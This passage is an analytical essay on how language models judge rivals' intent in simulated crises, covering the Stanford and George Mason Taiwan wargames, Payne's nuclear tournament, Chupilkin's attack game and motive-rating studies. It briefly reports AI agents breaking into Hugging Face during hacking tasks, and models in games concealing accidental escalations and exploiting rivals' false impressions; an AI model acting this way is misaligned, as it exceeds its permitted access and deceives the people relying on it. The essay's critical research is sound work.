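She also points to the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and asks how anyone could trust such a player to follow the rules or keep a secret. This is a weaker argument against a game like Stanford's, because those agents were working on hacking tasks, while GPT-4 only had to write a discussion and tick boxes. The argument would matter more in a long game where models could use software and contact other players.

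The Stanford results give Cohen's main point some support. A model that plays pacifists and sociopaths in much the same way is unlikely to reproduce an official's private grudge. Forgetfulness may be easier to imitate, because researchers could remove a different page of the briefing for each simulated official. They would still have to find out what people forget, which Cohen says is unclear.

The main argument for using models anyway is cost. *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the cost of a typical analytical wargame for the US government at hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars. It was published before Cohen's article, so it doesn't respond to her. Cheap repeated runs can show whether a reworded briefing or a new option changes what a model does. But *When the world's at stake*, in War on the Rocks, objects that a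 model playing a wargame provides data about models, not about the people who fight wars.

The Stanford game avoids part of this objection because it includes real experts for comparison. Cohen's concern remains, because most of the comparison is about how often each group chose an action. Suppose half of the officials in Washington overrate the threat from China because of old quarrels, and the other half underrate it because they are tired of false alarms. A model with neither bias could match their average exactly. In a real crisis, though, the president would hear from six of those officials, who might all overrate the threat or all underrate it.

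## The George Mason exercise: one human team and GPT-4 facing troops near Kinmen and Matsu

In December 2023, George Mason University ran an adapted version of the Stanford game in which China could react to the players' moves. A team of nine people played the American side in one game, and OpenAI's GPT-4 played it in another. Jaffer and Jones (2024) report in *Artificial Instinct* that the human team was more aggressive than GPT-4. In the last of three turns, both the team and GPT-4 learned that Chinese troops had taken up positions near Kinmen and Matsu, small islands that Taiwan holds. China then backed down in the team's game but seized the islands in GPT-4's.

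The human players took Stanford's six roles plus the deputy heads of the Justice, Commerce and Treasury departments. All had worked in government or for Congress, and at least five were lawyers. Only Heino Klinck's published biography mentions experience in Asia; he had overseen American defence policy for East Asia. GPT-4 played all nine deputies using the same scenario, with no information about them beyond their titles.

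Staff of the university's National Security Institute, which organised the game, played China. They were supposed to respond to the human team and GPT-4 separately. Everyone assumed that the president accepted the deputies' advice and that the government carried it out.

### The first two turns

The game opens with an American destroyer, the USS *Barry*, broken down near the strait and surrounded by Chinese ships. The human team ordered the navy to reach the destroyer, using lethal force if nothing milder worked. GPT-4 allowed force only if the Chinese directly threatened American ships or crews, and recommended high-level talks.

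In the second turn, China blocked trade routes, launched cyber attacks on Taiwan and jammed GPS signals in the strait. The human players remembered the "Tanker War" with Iran in the 1980s and threatened to have the navy escort merchant ships. They also ordered a covert cyber operation against the jamming. GPT-4 recommended stronger cyber defences, sanctions on some Chinese commanders and limited trade restrictions.

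Once the destroyer could sail again, the human team moved the safety of American personnel well down its list of goals. GPT-4 kept it first throughout the game, which led Jaffer and Jones to question whether a model can change its strategy without being told to. But GPT-4 may simply have been following its instructions. The original briefing, the Hoover Institution's *U.S.-PRC Crisis Simulation* (2023), lists protecting American service members as the president's first priority, and George Mason may have kept that slide.

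### Two army groups near the islands

Kinmen and Matsu lie just off the Chinese coast, far from Taiwan's main island. Midway through the third turn, both sides learned that China's 71st and 72nd Army Groups were on the mainland near the islands. The 73rd was on standby in case of escalation. China had also shot down one of its own satellites, and the debris made it harder for the United States to watch the region from orbit.

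This was a large force. The Hoover briefing lists only these three army groups as the ground forces of China's Eastern Theater Command. Each has seven brigades, two of them amphibious, so the two groups near the islands would have 14 brigades, four of them amphibious.

The buildup was more ambiguous than Xi's secret speech in the Stanford game. China could have been preparing to take the islands, preparing to invade Taiwan itself, trying to frighten the Americans into leaving, or getting ready in case they attacked first. The troops would need ships or helicopters to cross the water, so landing craft would have been a better clue, but the update didn't mention any. Destroying a satellite looks more like preparation for an attack, although a country that was bluffing might also do it to hide how little it had prepared.

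The two sides gave different advice:

| | Human team | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Kinmen and Matsu** | Do not use force to protect them, but tell China that taking them would be a significant escalation | Raise military readiness and prepare a rapid response in case of escalation |
| **Taiwan's main island** | Prepare to defend it, and tell China so | No specific commitment |
| **Shipping** | Escort ships through the strait if China keeps blocking it | No escorts |
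| **Economy** | Impose massive sanctions, including on Xi | Find other markets and increase production to soften a Chinese embargo on electronics |
| **Satellites** | Tell China that an attack on an American satellite is an act of war | Track the debris and explore legal action |

GPT-4 had been defensive until then. It explicitly linked the higher readiness to the troops near Kinmen and Matsu, which is good evidence that it was reacting to the buildup and not just to a worsening crisis.

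Jaffer and Jones interpret this advice as a willingness to defend the islands, but the "rapid response" in the published recommendation could also mean evacuating American citizens or reinforcing Taiwan.

### The same reading could produce both responses

The human team decided against using force to defend the islands because it thought nobody could defend them. This judgment was about geography and military strength, so the team could have made it even if it was certain that China was about to attack.

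The earlier formula for when to mobilise assumed that mobilising prevents all the harm of being unprepared. Suppose instead that it prevents the harm only with probability *q*. Preparing a defence is then the better choice when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *qU*)

Here *p* is the probability that China will attack the islands, *F* is the harm from preparing needlessly and *U* is the harm from losing them. Suppose *U* is four times *F* and both players put *p* at 60 per cent. A player who thinks a defence would work half the time should prepare whenever *p* is above 33 per cent, and so prepares to defend the islands. A player who thinks it would work one time in 20 should prepare only above 83 per cent, and so doesn't. The gap between these thresholds is wider in practice, because Americans would also die in a failed defence.

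The organisers tried to record some expectations with a questionnaire, on which each deputy individually ranked five possible Chinese responses from most to least expected. These included a direct invasion of Taiwan, negotiations and a misunderstanding of American intentions. Including the last option was a good idea because it let players say that China might be acting out of fear. But a player who ranked an invasion second could have thought it 40 per cent or 4 per cent likely, and the options did not include seizing only the small islands.

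Jaffer and Jones don't publish the human players' rankings, and GPT-4's are incomplete. GPT-4 ranked the goals of only four of the nine deputies in the first turn and none in the second. The staff chose not to repeat the unanswered questions, to keep the game realistic. In the third turn, they forgot to give GPT-4 the individual questionnaires. They also never asked it for detailed reasons, so there is no record of how it interpreted the troops' purpose.

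### Why China backed down against only one side

China moved its troops away from the islands and reopened military communications when it faced the human team. Against GPT-4, it took both islands and kept up a blockade to prepare for an invasion of Taiwan. The National Security Institute's *NSI Cyber and Tech Center Publishes New Report on Findings* (2024) summarizes the GPT-4 outcome as a decision to invade Taiwan, which makes the ending sound more final than it was.

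The human team's better result doesn't show that it read the buildup better. The China team chose its last move after seeing the American responses, and it may not have decided what the troops were for when they first appeared. It may have planned to take the islands unless the Americans looked ready to fight. In that case, the correct reading was the same in both games, and the endings differed only because the American responses did.

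The clearest readings on record are the China team's views of the Americans. The debriefs showed that the China team had thought the human team more serious and more willing to use force than GPT-4. GPT-4's decision to raise readiness apparently came too late to change that impression. The human team had in fact decided not to fight for the islands, but China left the islands alone anyway.

The threats that led to the retreat may have had little to do with Kinmen or Matsu. A week after the game, the National Security Institute's *U.S.-China Wargame Pitting Humans Against Generative AI Capabilities* (2023) attributed the retreat to America's clear intention to protect its assets and free trade through the strait.

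All this fits the deterrence model, in which an aggressive rival takes restraint as permission. But a frightened China might have seen the escorts and sanctions as the start of a war and attacked first. In that case, GPT-4's caution could have led to the better outcome.

Cautious models have done badly against hostile opponents elsewhere. *AI Arms and Influence* describes an earlier tournament in which models made nearly 32,000 decisions in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In this game, a player gains by betraying a partner who cooperates, but both do badly if both betray. OpenAI's models kept cooperating, with catastrophic results in hostile settings, while Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents. However, the tournament's rules guaranteed a reward for exploiting a cooperator, and nobody can be as sure that China would gain by seizing Kinmen.

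The China team also had reasons other than the advice itself to treat the two sides differently. Jaffer and Jones acknowledge that it was not fully separated from the human team's meetings. Nine former officials overheard discussing war may seem more determined than a computer's list of recommendations, even if the advice is the same. Jaffer, who co-wrote the report, founded and directs the institute and chaired the human team, so the China players were playing against their own boss.

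Jaffer and Jones add that the China players were American, so mirror imaging may have affected how they judged the two sides. The players might have backed down from threats that would deter an American government but not a Chinese one. In a fairer test, researchers would rewrite both sets of recommendations in the same style, hide who produced them and give them to several China teams, preferably including some China specialists.

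Even without these problems, the apparent effect of caution rests mostly on one decision, the China team's choice about whether to seize the islands. Jaffer and Jones describe the same Chinese moves in both games until the end. If the China team had a 50% chance of seizing the islands against any opponent, these two outcomes would still occur by chance one time in four.

### Whether GPT-4 would give the same advice again

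GPT-4 played only once, and its advice in this kind of crisis varies a lot. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) gave five models a slightly changed version of the Stanford game and let them answer in their own words. They collected 20 answers at a time and compared every pair with a program that scores the difference in meaning from 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones. Replacing words with synonyms produced an average score of 0.08, while changing the meaning produced 0.37. They treated scores of 0.25 or more as a sign of some real difference.

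All five models gave answers that varied in meaning, and GPT-4's varied most in the opening crisis. For most of the models, rewording the instructions without changing their meaning could change the advice more than the random choice of words did. A second George Mason game might therefore have ended without any rapid response near Kinmen and Matsu. These results cast less doubt on GPT-4's general caution, because two lists of advice can differ in almost every item and both be cautious.

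### Why GPT-4 looked more cautious than at Stanford

In the Stanford game, GPT-4 was more willing than the experts to use the AI weapon for targeting, but also more likely to hold fire unless fired upon. At George Mason, it was more cautious than the people in nearly every respect. The live opponent can't explain all of this caution, because GPT-4 was already more cautious in the first turn, before China had responded.

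Part of the gap may come from how the researchers described the results. Jaffer and Jones judged the advice as a whole, while the Stanford researchers counted ticked boxes. In the third turn at George Mason, GPT-4's advice roughly matches four boxes on Stanford's second menu: deterrence, foreign intelligence, information operations and diplomacy. The human team's advice roughly matches deterrence, defence, economic punishment and diplomacy. Stanford labels three of the four boxes as aggressive in each case, so GPT-4 and the human team would get the same score.

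The Stanford researchers had 48 expert teams, and George Mason had one. GPT-4 was cautious compared with the nine people on that team, but a different nine might have tried harder to avoid a fight.

GPT-4's task was different too. At Stanford it had to imitate a human team and write out a long discussion before choosing, and without the discussion its choices were less aggressive. Jaffer and Jones don't mention a simulated discussion. Some of the human players suspected that OpenAI's safety training had made GPT-4 cautious. That could be part of the explanation, but it would account for the difference from Stanford only if the two versions of GPT-4 had different training or the instructions changed the training's effect.

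The freedom to choose goals and moves may matter as well. The George Mason players ranked their own goals and could describe a course of action in their own words. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a game with similar freedom, in which models played two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. The models avoided war, even after the researchers gave one country new tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers instead told that country to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons.

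League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they say they can't tell whether goals or free-form moves made their first games calmer than other researchers' simulations. They propose running one scenario a few hundred times with a single model, varying the goals and the move format separately. The Taiwan crisis would suit this well, because researchers could give GPT-4's successors the same news about the three army groups, with and without a list of options and with and without the president's priorities.

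## Simulations in which models face other models

The George Mason staff never learned what GPT-4 thought the Chinese troops were for. Researchers can avoid this gap more easily when models play both sides, because they can ask a model the same questions before every move without disrupting the game. They can ask each player to predict its rival's next move, then score the prediction against what the rival does. They can also read everything each player wrote before choosing its own move.

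*AI Arms and Influence* is the most detailed study of this kind. Kenneth Payne of King's College London had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers through 21 simulated crises. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against itself. Over 329 turns, the models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning, roughly three times as many as President Kennedy and his advisers spoke in their recorded meetings during the Cuban missile crisis.

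### Reflection, forecast and decision

Payne loosely based the two states on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha has 1,944 nuclear warheads and 16 army divisions, while Beta has 347 warheads and 140 divisions. On each turn, both leaders simultaneously choose from 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the rival's cities. Each option has a value between −95 and 1,000, but the models saw only its description. Large exercises and troop deployments are worth 40, a full-scale assault 80 and a nuclear strike on a military target 450.

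Each turn had three phases. In the reflection phase, the model judged whether its rival had acted as announced and how good its own forecasts had been. In the forecast phase, it picked the option it expected the rival to choose next, gave its reasons and rated the risk of a miscalculation. In the decision phase, it publicly announced a move and privately chose one, which could be different. It also had to explain how its choice fitted its forecast.

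The model completed each phase before it started the next, so it couldn't write a forecast to justify a choice it had already made. The forecast might still have had little influence on the choice. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 often described its worsening position accurately but still responded mildly.

### How well the models predicted each other

Payne compared each forecast with the rival's actual move, using the hidden values:

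| Model | Average error, in points | Average lean | Forecasts within 50 points | Forecasts at least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 6 points too high | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 43 points too low | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 55 points too high | 51% | 8% |

GPT-5.2 tended to expect too little aggression from its rivals and Gemini too much, while Claude showed little bias in either direction. When their forecasts were too low, GPT-5.2 missed by an average of 135 points, Claude by 172 and Gemini by 179. Together with the table, these figures imply that GPT-5.2 forecast too low about half the time and the other two about a quarter of the time.

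GPT-5.2 probably underestimated other models by more than its overall average of 43 points. That average covers roughly 280 forecasts, 80 of which came from a 40-turn game between two copies of GPT-5.2 that never went beyond talk of using nuclear weapons. If those 80 forecasts were unbiased, GPT-5.2 underestimated Claude and Gemini by about 60 points on average.

The scores are much less useful for judging how models read a buildup. If a model predicts large exercises (40) and the rival launches a full-scale assault (80), the forecast is only 40 points off and counts as accurate, even though it missed the attack. Near the top of the scale, a model that predicts one kind of threat against cities (850) is 100 points off if the rival makes a slightly more serious one (950). The averages therefore mostly measure how well the models predicted nuclear moves.

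The worst forecasts came in games with a deadline. In one, GPT-5.2 had mostly acted with restraint for 18 turns, and on the 18th it threatened far more than it carried out. Gemini concluded that GPT-5.2 would stick to conventional war. GPT-5.2 then ordered several nuclear strikes because it was losing and the game was about to end. Israeli analysts made a similar mistake in 1973, when they relied on a record of harmless drills after the circumstances had changed. In another game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's habit of making empty threats might hide preparations for a real strike, but still forecast only another threat.

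Payne also found something close to mirror imaging. GPT-5.2, which usually did what it had announced, attributed Claude's habit of going further than announced to "poor self-calibration". It apparently did not consider that Claude might be doing this on purpose. But in a later turn of a similar crisis, GPT-5.2 wrote that Claude would skip steps whenever that suited it. A few quotations from 780,000 words can show that a model made a mistake at least once, but not how often.

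### A model that recognised the security dilemma

In one of Payne's scenarios, the briefing warns that the rival is preparing a massive nuclear first strike and that whoever strikes first will probably survive. Both leaders apparently received this warning, although neither was ordered to plan such a strike.

Claude, playing against Gemini, wrote on the fourth turn that both sides might be "misreading defensive preparations as offensive first-strike positioning". It called this a classic security dilemma and chose to de-escalate. It had been sceptical of the intelligence from the first turn, because another part of its briefing rated it only moderately reliable. Gemini, playing against GPT-5.2 in the same scenario, launched an all-out nuclear attack on the fourth turn.

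Gemini's attack is a poor example of a model misreading ambiguous evidence, because Payne had supplied the alarming interpretation in the briefing. A player that believed the briefing was wrong about its rival but had not reasoned badly. Claude's scepticism is more informative, because Claude had to notice that two parts of the briefing were inconsistent.

Recognising a spiral did not always make Claude more cautious. In a game against a copy of itself, it wrote that both sides were in an extremely dangerous spiral, then ordered several nuclear strikes. It argued that rivals everywhere would take a retreat as proof that pressure worked. The briefing had warned the declining power that backing down would bring more challenges. Claude saw the danger in both games but acted differently, so an observer judging only by its actions would have been wrong about how it read one of them.

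### Accidents that only one side knows about

When a model chose a move at the nuclear levels of the scale, the program had a 5, 10 or 15 per cent chance of replacing it with a move one to three steps higher. The chance depended on how high the model had rated the risk of a miscalculation. The program told the model that the escalation was an accident but showed its rival only the move. The rival was in much the same position as the Soviet officers who had to work out why a Korean airliner was in their airspace.

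Accidents happened on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games. No model told its rival that an escalation had been unintended, even though the instructions prompted the models to consider doing so. Some treated silence as an advantage. After one accident, Gemini planned to exploit the impression that it was more reckless than it really was.

According to *AI Arms and Influence*, the rivals interpreted these accidents as deliberate aggression, which Payne calls a textbook case of the fundamental attribution error. He supports this with two quotations but doesn't report how often it happened. In one quotation, written after an accident on Claude's side, Gemini concluded that Claude was willing to break international norms because it had gone further than announced in four of the last five turns. Even with a 15 per cent chance of an accident every turn, at least four accidents in five turns would happen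 only about 0.2 per cent of the time. Gemini was therefore probably right that most of those escalations were deliberate, even if the latest one was an accident.

The rivals also had no way to tell an accident from a deliberate escalation of the same size, because the two looked identical. Even a perfect reader with the same history would have given both the same probability of being an accident, so researchers can only check whether a rival's estimate of that probability was reasonable.

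Payne's figures allow a rough estimate of the probability that a surprise move was an accident. The models went at least 50 points beyond their announced moves about 106 times. Accidents make up at most 43 per cent of this count if it includes them, and about 30 per cent of all such surprises if it doesn't. A player that knew these rates should have considered an accident a serious possibility after a single surprise, especially from GPT-5.2, which exceeded its announcements much less often than Gemini did. In a better test, the researchers would tell every player that rivals can have accidents too, then ask for the probability that the rival's last move was one.

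The accidents also affect the other results. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that accidents could only make a move more aggressive, and that Payne counted the resulting moves as the models' own behaviour. All-out nuclear war occurred three times in the tournament. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases an accident raised a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2 to the maximum.

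The forecasts may have the same problem. Payne lists one of GPT-5.2's attacks at its value after the accident escalated it, which suggests that he scored forecasts against the escalated values. Accidents affected 46 of roughly 658 moves. If each added 200 points on average, accidents alone would make the models seem to underestimate their rivals by about 14 points. That is too little to explain GPT-5.2's bias, but more than twice the size of Claude's.

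Payne's program imposed at least one accident in 86 per cent of the games, so that figure is not evidence of poor judgment by the models. Some news reports nevertheless blamed the models for the accidents. TechSpot's *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes* presents the unintended escalations in those games as actions the models chose, and as evidence that they mishandled the fog of war. Tech Newsday's *AI war games show high rates of nuclear escalation* attributes them to miscalculation.

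In *Shall we play a game?*, his summary for general readers, Payne (2026) correctly wrote that all-out nuclear war happened "a couple of times by accident" and once by choice. The study itself explains the accidents clearly in several places but elsewhere describes GPT-5.2 as choosing strategic nuclear war, so a hurried reporter could easily have got the distinction wrong.

### Attack or do nothing

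Payne's crises were so complex that it is hard to tell which features made the models escalate. Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, reduced the security dilemma to a game in which two copies of a model simultaneously chose, in each period, to attack or do nothing. Any attack ended the game. From best to worst, the outcomes for a player were attacking a rival who did nothing, mutual peace, mutual attack, and doing nothing while the rival attacked. A game without an attack stopped after ten periods, but the players knew only that the number of periods was unknown.

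Chupilkin then changed one feature at a time by adding a third player, revealing that there were exactly ten periods, or letting the players send each other public messages. Each model played 20 games of each version, for a total of 320. The percentages of games that ended in war were:

| Model | Two players | Three players | Known end | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
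| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| **All models** | **65%** | **81.3%** | **100%** | **42.5%** |

In the basic version, 51 of the 52 wars began in the first period. The players had not yet seen their rival act, so they had no preparations to misread. They attacked because of the payoffs and what they already expected of an unknown opponent.

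Adding a third player raised the rate of war by 16.3 percentage points. Some of this increase was unavoidable, because one attacker is enough to start a war and there was one more potential attacker. If each model had been as ready to attack as before, and the players had decided independently, the rate would have risen to about 71 per cent. The rest suggests that the players became more aggressive, and the share of players who attacked rose from 49 to 62 per cent across all the games.

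GPT-5 explained one of its attacks by writing that attacking "guarantees I avoid the worst payoff". This rule for choosing under uncertainty doesn't depend on what the rival is likely to do, so a player who follows it will attack even if it thinks the rival is almost certainly peaceful. Claude Sonnet drew the opposite conclusion from the same game rules and held back to test whether the two sides could establish a lasting peace, since an attack would end the game.

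Chupilkin also sorted the explanations by their wording. Precaution or pre-emption was the main theme in 28 per cent of them with two players and in 34 per cent with three. These figures are hard to interpret because a two-player game produced 20 explanations if it stayed peaceful but only two if war broke out in the first period. The basic version must have produced about 186 precautionary explanations but only 79 attacks, so more than half of those explanations were for decisions not to attack.

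Chupilkin describes the models' explanations as arguments generated immediately before acting, but his prompt asks for the action first, then a message, then the reasoning. If the models answered in that order, they wrote their explanations after their choices. Payne avoids this problem by having the models reflect and forecast before they decide.

The payoffs also mean that an attack can't show that a player misread its rival. Suppose the four outcomes are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, and *p* is the probability that the rival attacks. In a single period, attacking brings 4 − 2*p* points on average and doing nothing brings 3 − 2*p*, so attacking is better by one point whatever the player believes about its rival. The hope of further peaceful periods is a reason to hold back, but an attack still doesn't reveal the player's estimate of *p*.

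A small change to the payoffs would make the attacks more informative. Suppose mutual peace were worth 4 points and attacking a passive rival 3. A player that put the probability of being attacked at *p* would expect 3 − *p* points from attacking and 4 − 3*p* from doing nothing, so it would gain by attacking only if *p* were above 50 per cent. If two copies of GPT-5 still went to war in the first period under those payoffs, fear would be a much more likely explanation.

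### Training text or the rules of the game

Rivera and colleagues found in 2024 that models escalated conflicts in simpler simulations, and Payne's later study brought the idea to a much wider audience. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* described AI decision-making in conflicts as "naturally prone to escalation". In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Payne said the models routinely used battlefield nuclear weapons.

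The best-known figure, nuclear use in 95 per cent of games, may be somewhat too high. Payne counted any move worth 450 points or more as nuclear use. That count includes two threats against cities, worth 850 and 950, which a state can make without firing anything. Accidents could also push a lesser move past 450. Most of the games probably involved nuclear strikes, but the published totals don't show exactly how many.

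In *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) think the models learned to escalate from what people have written. The classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats, commitment and resolve, and much less has been written about how to end a nuclear crisis or accept a defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. Officials express their doubts in private, so those doubts rarely end up in training data. A model could therefore overestimate how readily leaders would use these weapons.

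Panda and Reddie call this explanation plausible but say that reasoning about how models weigh such influences is very uncertain. They also say Payne suggests that training on human ratings makes models escalate, but his main hypothesis is closer to the opposite. He thinks this training restrained GPT-5.2 until a deadline meant it would certainly lose unless it escalated.

League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, suggest that the cause is the players' assigned objective. In their border-dispute games, the models went no further than nuclear demonstrations until the third game, when the researchers gave one country, Red, the objective of settling the dispute on its own terms.

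Each game was run only a few times, so this could be chance. Red may also have kept the nuclear weapons it had received in the second game, so the effect could come from having both the weapons and the objective. The instruction to win the dispute also gave Red aggressive aims, so if Blue read Red's preparations as the start of an attack, it was probably right. The third game may therefore show that models fight when told to win, but it isn't evidence that they mistake harmless actions for threats.

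Payne's rules also gave the players a reason to escalate. Whoever chose the higher move gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a big enough lead won the game. A model that conceded while its rival did not would lose territory and get little in return. No model used any of the eight options for concessions or withdrawal in 21 games, which is less surprising under these rules, but it is still striking that none tried even a symbolic gesture when it was losing.

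The briefings also encouraged escalation. GPT-5.2's average move rose from 78 points in games without a deadline to 200 in games with one, while Claude's barely changed. Payne attributes this mainly to the deadline. But one of the scenarios with a deadline also included a warning of a nuclear first strike, and in another the enemy was plotting to overthrow the government. He acknowledges that he can't fully separate the deadline's effect from that of the rest of the scenario.

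Built-in aggression alone looks like a poor explanation for these results, because whether Claude or GPT was more peaceful depended on the game. In Payne's games, Claude Sonnet 4 used or threatened nuclear strikes more often than the other two models, and GPT-5.2 was the most restrained when there was no deadline. In Chupilkin's basic game, Claude Sonnet never attacked, while GPT-5 went to war in 95 per cent of its games. The studies used different model versions, which may explain part of the reversal.

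Chupilkin's results also support both sides of the dispute. Under the same rules, nearly every game between copies of GPT-5 led to war and no game between copies of Claude Sonnet did, so the outcome clearly depends partly on the model. But it also depends on the rules, because Sonnet went to war in every game when it was told that there were exactly ten periods.

Training text could well influence how a model pursues its objective. League and Dawson describe a set of Napoleonic games in which France always invaded Russia in 1812, regardless of what had happened earlier in the game. The models were apparently repeating history. In a game about a modern border crisis, the same tendency could produce an escalation drawn from Cold War books in the training text.

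The single-model experiment League and Dawson propose could show whether objectives matter, but not whether training text does, because one model has only one training history. To test the effect of training text, researchers could train one copy of a model further on accounts of crises that ended peacefully and another on accounts of crises that ended in war, then have both play the same game. If the copy trained on crises that ended in war escalated more, Panda and Reddie's explanation would look considerably stronger.

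RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes other AI simulations that ended less dramatically. Nuclear strikes were usually limited, and the most common outcomes were stalemates, pauses and bargaining. A researcher who calls a model aggressive should therefore name the game, the objective and the model version. A model that escalates in every game may still be reading its rivals correctly.

### The missing human players

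No people played these simulations, so they don't show that models misread their rivals more than people do. Payne contrasts the models' willingness to use nuclear weapons with the restraint of real leaders since 1945. But Payne's game rewarded the more aggressive move with territory, and nobody actually died, so officials who played it might use nuclear weapons too. League and Dawson point out that wargames generally give players a strong bias towards action.

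The forecasts also lack a human baseline, so it is unclear whether an average error of 97 points is large. A retired general might too have concluded from 18 turns of restraint that GPT-5.2 would not use nuclear weapons on the 19th. In Chupilkin's game, people might attack in the first period as well, since attacking a passive rival ranks above peace.

Researchers could add human forecasts without organising another 21 wargames. Payne has published his full results, so experts could read the briefing and history that a model had at a given turn and predict the rival's next move from the same list of options. An expert could probably make 20 forecasts in an afternoon. If, for example, experts underestimated Claude's moves by 90 points and GPT-5.2 underestimated them by 60 on the same turns, then GPT-5.2, which Payne calls optimistic, would be less optimistic than the experts.

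## Short scenario tests of how models judge intent

In a long simulated crisis, it is hard to tell which detail a model was reacting to. Short scenario tests are simpler because researchers write only a paragraph or two, change one feature and compare the answers. A model can answer thousands of these questions in a day, and people can answer the same ones.

No published study appears to have run the ideal test, in which people and models read about the same ambiguous buildup and judge what it was for. The closest comparisons between people and models involve judging the intent of colleagues, not armies. In the main tests about war, models choose what to do, and there is no human group.

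### Why a doctor reported a colleague

Hostile attribution bias is the habit of assuming harmful intent when intent is unclear. Psychologists measure it with questionnaires about ambiguous incidents. *Automated scoring of the Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire* (2025) used a language model to score people's answers to one such questionnaire. A model could score those answers well and still answer the questionnaire very differently itself.

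Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, compared models' own judgments with those of two groups of 125 and 742 people. The people and models read about a doctor who learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for services never provided. The doctor either says nothing or reports it to the hospital, the authorities or a newspaper. They then rated the doctor's character and, on a scale from 1 to 6, the doctor's possible motives.

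The models agreed with people about which choices deserved more praise. In the smaller group's version, the correlations between models' and people's average character ratings ranged from 0.90 to 0.95. But on average the models rated the wish to harm others 1.07 points lower than people did, and the wish to help 1.13 points higher. They also reacted differently when the doctor reported the fraud instead of staying silent:

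| | Change in wish to help | Change in wish to harm |
|---|---|---|
| **People** | −0.01 | +0.66 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +1.74 | −0.20 |
| GPT-4o | +2.60 | −0.15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2.15 | +0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.65 | +0.26 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +3.52 | −0.38 |

People saw a report as a possible attack on the colleague. Two models were also suspicious, but less so, and the other three became slightly less suspicious. A researcher who asked only whether the doctor was a good person would have missed this, just as a researcher who records only a mobilisation order misses why a council gave it.

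The models were not necessarily wrong, because nobody decided what the invented doctor really wanted. People may have been too suspicious.

Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, repeated the test with four newer Claude models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, and found the same tendency. All four gave a doctor who reported the fraud lower hostility ratings than people did, by 0.08 to 1.71 points depending on the model and on whom the doctor told.

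Wu and Shi also compared free-text explanations for a similar story about an insurance employee. Between 8.5 and 16.3 per cent of people, depending on the version, wrote that the employee wanted to harm or embarrass his colleagues. Google's Gemma 4 12B gave this explanation in at most 1 per cent of its answers. When the researchers added a sentence giving the employee a grudge, the model's figure rose to between 55 and 93 per cent. With a control sentence about moving an armchair instead, it was 7 per cent or less.

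The gap in free text may exaggerate the difference between people and Gemma. Someone who thinks revenge is the second most likely motive might mention only the first. Gemma might put the same motive first in all 100 of its answers, whereas 201 people won't all agree on one. The lower ratings are better evidence that Gemma is less suspicious, because each motive was rated separately.

Gemma could also have represented intent to harm internally without reflecting it in its ratings. To check, Wu and Shi described 70 everyday events in four versions, each stating a different motive. They used these texts to find patterns in Gemma's internal activity that went with each motive, then looked for the same patterns just before Gemma gave its ratings. The signal for intent to harm was weak, and the ratings for it were similarly low. For duty and concern for others, the ratings were much higher than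 the signal. Gemma's ratings therefore seem to overstate good motives relative to its internal activity, but not to understate intent to harm.

This evidence comes from one fairly small model, and the method finds only simple patterns. The intervals for intent to harm are also odd. In both main comparisons, the estimate equals the lower limit, so the result needs to be replicated.

### From colleagues to armies

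A model's generous reading of a whistleblower is weak evidence of how it will read Kestria's brigades. Many people approve of reporting fraud, and a model's training may have taught it to approve too, but fewer people approve of massing troops on a border. Kestria also has reasons to deceive its neighbour, and a reader who knows this should give its announcements less weight. Models do not read every actor generously either. In Payne's nuclear crises, Gemini 3 Flash predicted that its rivals would be more aggressive than they were.

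Wu and Shi's method applies here better than their result does. Researchers could add to the Kestria file that its president has sworn revenge for a lost war, and use a harmless sentence about the president's travel plans as a control. Suppose the grudge raises the experts' average probability of attack from 20 to 35 per cent and a model's from 5 to 60. It would then have multiplied the experts' odds by about two and the model's by more than 28. This model would tend to miss attacks when the file gave no motive and to raise false alarms when it did. Wu and Shi's study can't show whether Gemma overreacts in this way, because no people read the version with the grudge.

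*Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?* (2024) found that older models tended to give a behaviour the same score whether a person or a robot performed it, while people distinguished between the two. A model that does this might read four brigades the same way whether they belonged to a rival or an ally.

At least one study has used a real buildup. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) gave models accounts of American forces gathering while talks continued in Geneva and Omani mediators reported "significant progress". All the models had just described strikes as imminent, but their answers differed on how much the talks mattered. Some treated the talks as evidence that diplomacy was still viable, while others said the buildup had created its own momentum.

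Either interpretation could be reasonable, since a government may gather forces to strengthen its position in talks or use talks to hide a planned attack. Researchers could test how much the talks affected each model's judgment by running the same briefing with and without the mediators' report. They could run the same test with experts, but only those who didn't know how the crisis ended.

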